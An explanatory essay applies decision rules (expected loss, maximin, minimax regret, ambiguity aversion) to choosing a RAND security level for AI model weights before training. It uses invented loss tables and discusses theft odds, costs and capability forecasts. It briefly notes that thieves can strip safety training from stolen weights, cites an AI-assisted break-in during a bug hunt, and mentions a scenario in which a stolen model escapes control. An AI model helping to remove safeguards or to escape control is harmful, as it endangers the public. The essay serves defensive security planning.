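# Choosing a default security level for AI model weights before training: expected loss, maximin, minimax regret and ambiguity aversion

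## The decision: how strongly to protect a model that does not yet exist

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can write, program or reason. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, so a company that trains such models has to decide how strongly to protect the file from thieves. It has to decide early because the strongest protection takes years to build, but it can't find out what a model can do, and so how much harm a stolen copy could cause, until the model exists. The default level is the protection in force for a training run until evidence about the finished model justifies a change. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for making this kind of choice under uncertainty, and applying different rules to the same facts can lead to different levels.

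### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

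Customers use a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these controls apply to a stolen copy running on the thief's own machines. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection either. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, pointed out that a thief who has the weights can remove the safety training. The thief could then pass the unrestricted version on to others, a risk that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among its reasons for protecting weights in hardware.

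Theft of weights also differs from most security failures because the victim cannot end it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using models remotely, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, closing the route would not have stopped them from using the copy. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral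 in January 2024.

The defender does have one advantage in the size of the file. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and that moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard. Employees can, however, remember the ideas behind a model and take them elsewhere, and RAND has drawn up a separate scale for protecting those ideas.

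### Five levels and their attackers

RAND's scale for securing model weights has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins. With help from some thirty experts, it scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker could use the method that the defence counters.

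| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
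| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into the hardware, four independent layers |
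| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, but none guarantees security. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, and for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly make that claim. The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require but much less on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

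The scale also does not determine which level a given model needs. RAND states explicitly that the levels relate security measures to the attackers they are likely to stop, and that the developer (or a regulator) must judge how much security is enough. They can use a decision rule to make that judgement.

### Why the default comes before the evidence

Training produces weights from its first steps. Developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. A late checkpoint can do nearly everything the finished model can. If tests then show that the model is dangerous, the developer can raise the security level, but this does not secure a checkpoint that someone has already stolen.

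A model's weights can be stolen even if the model is never released. Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and intended for internal use only. RAND foresaw that developers would have models they had not yet assessed, and suggested that developers might one day apply protections by default to potentially risky models that are still awaiting assessment.

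The other reason is lead time. The fullest account of it is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 from the SL5 Task Force. The group wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and this first version covers the measures that they must plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add these at short notice once they are urgently needed. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public.

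Buildings take time because the rooms that house the system need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, with shielding against the stray radio signals that computers emit, and builders have to design most of this in from the start. Chips take longer than buildings. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors that keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or gets at the hardware itself, and they find that current commercial chips fall short. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so a developer has to persuade them while the chip is still being designed. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times, so a company needs a vetting operation before it can staff the rooms.

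Some of the requirements affect how the training run is designed. The draft requires the machines that handle weights to sit in enclaves, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can flow out. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible. A developer that planned its run around distant data centers linked by fast cables could hardly move to SL5 halfway through.

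The Task Force proposes that developers build the slow parts of SL5 now, so that they could activate it within six months of deciding to. That would help a great deal, though six months is still a long time to leave a dangerous model at a lower level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes among other measures small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, they could house a model whose importance became clear only after training. This would make a low default easier to correct, but it could not protect the checkpoints saved during training.

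For now, no developer can simply choose SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The Institute for Progress essay similarly argues that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years from being able to do it. The 2026 draft still leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. A developer therefore makes the decision in two stages. Years ahead, it decides which security levels it will be able to provide for a future training run, and shortly before the run, it picks a default from the levels it has.

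### Where developers stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account.

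Anthropic's objection is partly fair. Many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL2, such as the software through which staff access the weights, are invisible from outside, so an outsider could score them too low, though an outsider could also miss holes. But Anthropic's own assessment is not much more favorable. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. One would expect a company near SL3 to exclude such states, but SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders gives some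 support to Rosen's "not even fully".

Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed informally that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If both judgements are roughly right, the companies advanced by at most about one level in a year and a half.

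A rating of this kind applies to a company, not to any one model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). It can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing, because it measures defences against attackers, and attackers improve. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used an Anthropic model to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, not a hostile attack, according to Rao (*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). But if AI lets three people do what used to take a much larger group, defences that once earned an SL3 rating may no longer deserve it.

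In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of models. A developer that always chose the highest level it could reach would accept these restrictions and risk slower development even for models that few people want to steal.

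### The choice in the terms of decision theory

In the terms of decision theory, the choices are the security levels that the developer could put in force for the run, and the outcomes, also called states of the world, are the ways the model's capability might turn out. The developer does not control the outcome and does not yet know it. Each pair of a level and an outcome has a loss, which is the cost of the security plus the expected damage from theft. A loss table shows these losses, with a row for each level and a column for each outcome. With strong security around a mediocre model, the loss is mostly wasted money and time, while with weak security around a model that could help someone build a weapon, it is mostly expected damage.

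Theft of the weights is also uncertain, so each expected loss in the table includes the damage a theft would do multiplied by the probability that one occurs. The entries are therefore already averages over theft and no theft. A cautious rule that selects the worst entry in a row finds the worst capability outcome for that security level, but not the worst possible event, in which the model is dangerous and the thief succeeds.

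Two people who accept the same decision rule and the same forecast can still disagree about the default if only one of them includes losses outside the company in the table. The developer pays for the security, but most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. The IFP essay gives this as one of two reasons why companies spend less on security than society would want. The other is fear of falling behind competitors who spend less.

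The rules differ most in how they treat probabilities, so it helps to separate risk from ambiguity. Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn of a hundred balls, and you lose money if it is red. If you know that half the balls are red, you face risk, because the result is uncertain but you know its probability. If you know only that the balls are some mixture of red and black, you face ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, and many writers call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty. You could still assume a probability of one half in the second case. Much of the disagreement between the rules is about whether you should treat that assumption exactly like a known probability of one half.

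A developer choosing a default level is closer to the second urn, where the mix of balls is unknown. It can forecast a probability distribution over capability outcomes, but different reasonable methods may give different forecasts, and it has no equivalent of a ball count to settle which is right. The probability of theft is at least as uncertain. RAND found that its experts agreed far more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do, so the ambiguity is worst for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. RAND also warned that estimates based on detected attacks would be too low, since most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years.

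Four families of rules turn a loss table into a choice:

- Under the expected-loss rule, the developer weights each loss by the forecast probability of its capability outcome and chooses the level with the lowest average.
- Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, ignores probabilities and picks the level whose largest loss is smallest (the name comes from stating the rule in gains, where one maximises the minimum).
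- Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage, another statistician, picks the level whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the loss suffered minus the loss of the level that would have been best for the outcome that occurred.
- An ambiguity-averse rule works with several forecasts at once and gives extra weight to those under which a choice does badly.

The expected-loss rule needs a single forecast that the developer is willing to act on. Maximin and minimax regret need no forecast, but they depend heavily on which capability outcomes the developer includes in the table, since one extreme outcome can decide the result. Ambiguity-averse rules need a set of forecasts, and someone has to decide which forecasts are reasonable enough to include.

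## The losses: security costs, theft odds and damage

The decision rules are easier to compare when they all use the same loss table. The table below is for an imaginary developer choosing SL2, SL3, SL4 or SL5 as the default for a training run. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and to make a different level best for each capability outcome, so the table illustrates how the rules behave but not which level a real developer should pick.

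### A worked example

The finished model can turn out in four ways, and a theft does more damage in each than in the one before:

- **A:** the model is no more harmful than models that anyone can already download (damage 0).
- **B:** it is useful to criminals or small groups (damage 20).
- **C:** it is useful to states or expert teams (damage 100).
- **D:** it can automate AI research (damage 1,000).

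Each security level has a cost, counted as the extra above SL2, and a probability that someone steals the weights.

| Level | Cost above SL2 | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SL3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| SL4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| SL5 | 60 | 0.02 |

The loss for any pair of level and outcome is then

loss = security cost + probability of theft × damage.

For example, the loss for SL3 in outcome C is 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 32. The loss table shows the result of the same calculation for every combination of security level and outcome.

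| Level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| SL3 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 302 |
| SL4 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 110 |
| SL5 | 60 | 60.4 | 62 | 80 |

A developer that knew the outcome in advance would choose SL2 for A, SL3 for B, SL4 for C and SL5 for D. Each step up is justified if the damage from a theft would exceed the added cost divided by the reduction in the probability of theft. Moving from SL2 to SL3 costs 2 and lowers that probability by 0.2, so the threshold is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 units of damage. Moving to SL4 costs another 8 and lowers it by another 0.2, so the threshold is 40. Moving to SL5 costs another 50 and lowers it by only 0.08, so the threshold is 625.

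The example assumes that the developer can't recover its security spending if the model turns out harmless, and that it gains nothing by delaying the decision. The example also leaves open how likely each outcome is, which is a matter for forecasting.

Reading one unit as a billion dollars makes these numbers easier to compare with real ones, but nothing in the table depends on that scale.

### What the levels cost

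No one seems to have published the cost of taking a frontier developer from SL2 to SL3, or from SL3 to SL4. RAND says only that cost and effort "rise significantly" with the level. Its description of SL4 suggests that part of the increase comes from shrinking the parts of the system an attacker could reach until staff can thoroughly check what remains, often by hand. RAND expects this to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the lower levels do.

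RAND's experts disagreed about how much some security measures would help and how much they would disrupt legitimate work. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought this would be a very useful defence that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and do that work severe harm. A developer that asked two of these experts to fill in the SL4 row might therefore get two quite different rows.

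The only dollar figure for SL5 comes from IFP's essay, which says that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The loss table should count only the cost that security adds, so IFP's figure isn't comparable with the table's invented 60, even though the two look close. Much of IFP's figure could be the price of a data center that the developer would have bought anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the capital cost of an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data center at nearly $40 billion. Nobody appears to have published the added cost of SL5 security alone.

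Other estimates are of the time needed. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) describes a top-priority government effort that goes from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months. Dean's scenario includes AI systems with superhuman hacking skills and a government already alarmed by a theft, so twelve months is a fast case. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops leaned towards more than six months, even with such government help.

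Slower research may be a bigger loss than the money spent on secure buildings. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how state-proof security would affect research. Researchers would need to wait for approval before running experiments or using certain tools. They might be unable to export large results, because the data could reveal too much about the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. Safety research would suffer most, according to the essay, because much of it involves experimenting on the most capable model to see how it responds. The essay gives no percentages for these effects.

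Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about protecting research ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they find that the two lowest levels impose a minimal burden, while levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how an organisation works. They think security conflicts with productivity more for ideas than for weights, since ideas appear in conversations and documents as well as on servers. The burden they describe is therefore better read as an upper limit for weight security.

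The Apollo essay also points to a cost that the loss table gets wrong. Strong security would restrict researchers' use of the latest models to speed up their own work. Little research would be lost if the model is a mediocre researcher, but a great deal would be lost if it is as good as the people it would assist, as in outcome D. The table assigns SL5 the same cost of 60 in every column. If lost research added over 30 more to the cost of SL5 than to the cost of SL4 in outcome D, SL4 would be the better level even there.

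Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* uses "security doomer" for someone who believes that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage calls this view reasonable but rejects it, and thinks weights are worth protecting. In the example, either belief could rule out SL5, which stops being the best level for outcome D if its cost rises above 90 or its probability of theft rises above 0.05.

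### How likely theft is

The most detailed evidence comes from the scores behind RAND's security levels. For each method of attack, RAND estimated the chance that one operation by a given class of attacker would succeed. The scores run from 1 to 5 in bands of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%.

| Method | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
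|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A large stock of unknown software flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting into an isolated network digitally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bribery is almost certain to fail for the second class of attacker but likely to work for the third, which is one reason SL3 has so many measures against insiders. An ordinary state operation has a 20–40% chance of getting into an isolated network digitally, while a top-priority one has a 60–80% chance. That fits RAND's decision to surround the isolated network with many other defences at SL5.

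These percentages estimate the chance that an attack brings a thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so they can't be used directly as theft odds in the loss table. RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, with a particular defence added only when the attack targeted that defence. A theft that needed three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

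Repeated attempts, however, raise the odds of theft. If twenty independent operations target the weights during the model's life, and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The loss table needs this overall probability, and calculating it requires an estimate of how many serious attempts a developer will face, which RAND does not provide.

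Dean's *Security Forecast* comes closer to giving a number for each level. It counts a developer as having reached a level if the developer has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Two independent attempts at that standard would give a theft probability of about 10%, the invented figure for SL4, and six would give about 26%. The invented figure for SL5, 2%, is lower than the 5% that the standard allows for a single attempt. At 5%, SL5 and SL4 tie at 110 in outcome D. But Dean's 95% defines what each level should achieve, and nobody has measured whether RAND's list of defences achieves it. The 95% also doesn't cover attackers from a higher class, who are the main worry for a company at SL3.

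The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted, because a leak need not involve a break-in. But the record is short and victims may not notice the best operations for years, so the lack of confirmed thefts doesn't show that theft is rare. Dean's poll of security professionals found strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. People who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than most, though they also know more about it.

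Developers' own policies do not supply the missing odds of theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it should devote to containment and setting no quantitative threshold for security. The review quotes Anthropic's aim for models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which could describe many different probabilities. The example's missing column is the likelihood of attacks at each level of security and model capability, which the group multipliercg lists in *Securing AI from exfiltration* as something that still has to be worked out.

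The disagreement among RAND's experts over SL4 and SL5 is large enough to change the table's results. If those who thought SL3 sufficient against any attacker are right, SL3 should have the theft probability of 0.02 that the example assigns to SL5. The SL3 row then becomes 2, 2.4, 4 and 22, and SL3 is the best level in every outcome except A. If instead nothing seriously hinders a top-priority state operation, SL5 is no safer than SL4 but costs the developer 50 more in every column.

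### What a theft would do

A developer whose weights are stolen keeps its own copy but loses some of the advantage the weights gave it over competitors. This loss is the easiest part of the damage to estimate, but training cost is a misleading measure of it, because the lost advantage could be worth much less than the training run or much more. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and projections for late 2027 range from one to three billion dollars per model.

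The example sets this commercial loss to zero in outcome A. That is wrong for a real company but makes little difference to the choice. Even if a theft destroyed the entire value of a $3 billion run, the damage would be 3, well below the 10 at which SL3 becomes worth its cost.

For outcome B, the closest thing to a measurement is the damage from past cyberattacks. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, malicious software that wiped computers at many organisations, did more than $10 billion of damage in total. If one unit is a billion dollars, the 20 in the table is about twice that. This gives a sense of scale for cyberattacks, but it is a poor guide to the first scenario on multipliercg's list, in which terrorists use a stolen model to build a biological weapon. Such an attack could do more damage than anything in outcome C, so a developer that took it seriously might rank B as worse than C.

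The damage also depends on what the thief could have done without the theft. *Sovereign by necessity?* remarks that a determined state can always build last year's model. If so, theft gives a state a head start, and the damage is whatever the state can do with it. *AI Security Priorities* says the head start could be years of technological advantage. The Apollo essay predicts that, if powerful AI arrives soon, several groups will be less than a year behind the leader, partly because of theft. The 100 in outcome C would look too low for a head start of years and perhaps too high for one of less than a year. There is no agreed way to convert a year of national advantage into dollars.

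The thief's running costs also limit the damage. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which training stops growing and developers get better results by using a hundred times more computing power each time they run the model. The weights would then be worth only the training cost they save, and a thief who wanted to use the model as widely as its developer does would face much larger running costs. Training costs show no sign of levelling off, so only the part of the argument about running costs applies today. It matters most in outcome B, because computing power is harder for a criminal group to get than for a state.

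No estimate exists for outcome D. In one of multipliercg's scenarios, a thief takes a model that can improve itself, uses it to create a superintelligence and loses control of it. One could defend almost any number for that damage, and the 1,000 used here, ten times the damage in C, is only an assumption made for the example. Because column D contains the largest loss for every level, much of what the rules recommend will depend on a number that has no evidence behind it.

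### Stronger models attract stronger thieves

The example gives each security level a single probability of theft, regardless of what the model can do. But real attackers choose their targets, and hardly anyone would spend a billion dollars to steal a model that is no better than a free one. Thiergart and colleagues name an AI company close to fully automating its research as a primary use case for SL5, because states would have strong incentives to acquire the company's model or to stop a rival from having it.

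So the theft probabilities should rise from left to right across the table. Suppose that in outcome D the strongest states make the theft a top priority, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 at SL4 and from 0.02 to 0.1 at SL5. The losses in D become 510 at SL4 and 160 at SL5, so SL5's advantage grows from 30 in the original table to 350. These probabilities are invented, like the first set, but the direction of the change is fairly safe to assume. Using a single probability for each level makes weak security look better in outcome D than it is.

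The security level also affects who the thief is likely to be. The Apollo essay argues that security below SL5 is still worth having because it leaves fewer parties able to steal the model. A leading intelligence agency that stole a dangerous model would not want terrorists to have it either, and might guard its copy. SL3 should stop most criminals, so a successful thief at that level is more likely to be a state, and a state has little use for the model in outcome B. The loss of 8 for SL3 in that column is therefore probably too high.

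The steps between security levels differ in size. Dean lists the attackers' budgets from RAND's definitions as $1,000, $10,000, $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion, so each is 10 or 100 times the one before. In the example, the step from SL4 to SL5 costs 25 times as much as the step from SL2 to SL3 and removes less than half as much theft risk. A developer that can't decide between SL3 and SL5 therefore has no reason to think SL4 is a compromise halfway between them.

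### Who bears the loss

The damage figures in the example are meant to cover everyone a theft would harm. A company that counted only its own losses would use smaller figures. IFP's essay gives the case of a foreign state that plants hidden access in an AI system for use in a future war. That access doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

Suppose the developer bears a fifth of the damage and the full cost of security. The damage in the four outcomes falls to 0, 4, 20 and 200, and the losses become:

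| Level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| SL3 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 | 62 |
| SL4 | 10 | 10.4 | 12 | 30 |
| SL5 | 60 | 60.08 | 60.4 | 64 |

The best level drops by one level in each of the three dangerous outcomes, to SL2 in B, SL3 in C and SL4 in D. This developer would never want SL5, even if it knew that its model could automate AI research. It might apply its decision rule perfectly and still choose a level that protects everyone else too little. The fraction is made up, and nobody has estimated the true one.

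Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security, according to Faisal. Mehta reports that she told the *Financial Times* the companies should be required to do more. A requirement would bind a company regardless of its own loss table. Public funding would change the losses in that table, and IFP's essay proposes that the government own the SL5 facilities. If the public paid four fifths of the security cost in the example, every loss to the developer would be exactly a fifth of the loss to society, and the best levels would be the same as they were originally.

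### Ranking losses and measuring them

Because so little evidence supports the numbers, a rule that depends less on their exact values is attractive. Maximin compares losses but never adds or subtracts them, so it requires only a ranking. Squaring every number in the original table doesn't change which of any two losses is larger, so maximin still picks the same level.

Squaring the losses can change which level the expected-loss rule selects. Suppose a fair coin decides between outcomes B and D. SL4 has an average loss of (12 + 110) ÷ 2 = 61 and SL5 has 70.2, so the rule selects SL4. After squaring, the averages are 6,122 for SL4 and about 5,024 for SL5, so the rule selects SL5. A developer that might not survive a very large loss could reasonably regard a loss of 100 as more than ten times as bad as a loss of 10, and squaring is one way to represent that.

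Minimax regret is also sensitive to the scale used for losses because it subtracts one loss from another. Compared with the best level in each outcome, SL4 loses 30 more in outcome D and SL5 loses 60 more in outcome A. If the losses are squared, these differences become 5,700 and 3,600, so the smaller regret becomes the larger. Ambiguity-averse rules generally average losses under several forecasts, so they need a measured scale for the same reason as the expected-loss rule.

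A measured scale here means one on which the sizes of the gaps between losses are meaningful, as they are on a thermometer. Any unit will do, since converting the whole table from dollars to euros would not change any rule's answer, but a developer has to say how many times larger one gap is than another.

Maximin's advantage of needing only a ranking of losses is smaller than it looks. Someone must still judge whether SL5 wasted on a harmless model is worse than SL3 around a model that governments want to steal. Every entry in this table also includes a probability of theft multiplied by a damage, and that multiplication requires a numerical estimate of the damage. A developer could avoid measuring only by ranking the sixteen combinations of level and outcome directly, by judgement.

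## Forecasting capability before training

The loss table doesn't include the probabilities of the four capability outcomes. To estimate them before a training run, the developer has to predict the model's capabilities from the resources going into it and the record of earlier models. The most reliable predictions of this kind are of a quantity only loosely related to how dangerous the model will be.

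### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, the first large stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers call its error at this task the loss, but it has nothing to do with the losses in the loss table, and "prediction error" is a clearer name. A scaling law is an equation that relates this error to the resources used. One common form is

prediction error = floor + a × C^(−b),

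where C is the computing power spent on training. Researchers estimate the floor, a and b from small, cheap runs and then extrapolate to the large one. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Such extrapolations work well enough that developers plan expensive runs around them.

A developer cannot tell from a low prediction error what the model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of these showed a different trend there.

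The models in those studies were small by current standards, and the tasks were public tests of skills such as reading comprehension and common sense, so 39% is not an estimate for dangerous abilities. The tasks on which performance jumped are still a warning for security, because small runs on such tasks don't show how well the large model will perform. More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same prediction error have the same abilities, provided that their pretraining data are the same. But a developer training its largest model yet expects a lower error than any of its earlier models reached, so it has no model with that error to test. It will also train the model further after pretraining, which a scaling law for pretraining does not cover.

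### How accurate forecasts have been

Most forecasters therefore extrapolate from the test scores of earlier models rather than use prediction error. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of doing this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), using 38 models and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next. For the best models of their time, the typical error (root mean square) ranged from 8.2 percentage points for the best method to 19.7 for the worst. The two best methods started from a model's release date rather than the computing power used to train it, perhaps because the date also reflects improvements in training methods.

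Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026, which makes it possible to check them against what happened. So does a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores of 2025, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues, with well-optimised tools | Result at the end of 2025 |
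|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which some scores more than doubled. The largest misses were on Cybench, the benchmark closest to the capabilities a thief might want, where the survey was 20 points too low and Pimpale and colleagues were 16 points too low. Part of the survey's error came from expectations about publication rather than AI progress. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a security test. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited respondents mainly through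 its posts on X and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not generally sceptical about AI progress.

Forecasts have also been too high. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. A developer therefore can't correct its forecasts simply by raising them all.

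A developer choosing a security level cares more about whether a model will cross a danger threshold than about its exact score. In questions closer to that concern, survey respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in several areas during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, but the biggest error was on CBRN risks, which have the worst potential harm. Many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons.

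Even a forecast with an accurate median can misjudge the probability of rare outcomes like D. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt on forecasts for 2021 to 2023. Results on benchmarks such as the mathematics test MATH fell in the far right tail of the distributions that AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) had given. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same kind of underestimate on three benchmarks, including MATH. These forecasts are old, and people may have learned from them. But they were overconfident as well as too low, and an overconfident forecaster will give outcome D too little probability.

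Single benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Composite indices address this by combining many benchmarks. For instance, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a statistical model that assigns each question a difficulty and each AI model a capability, and bases its final estimate only on questions that at least one of the three strongest reference models got wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar index and finds that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extrapolating the index in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress.

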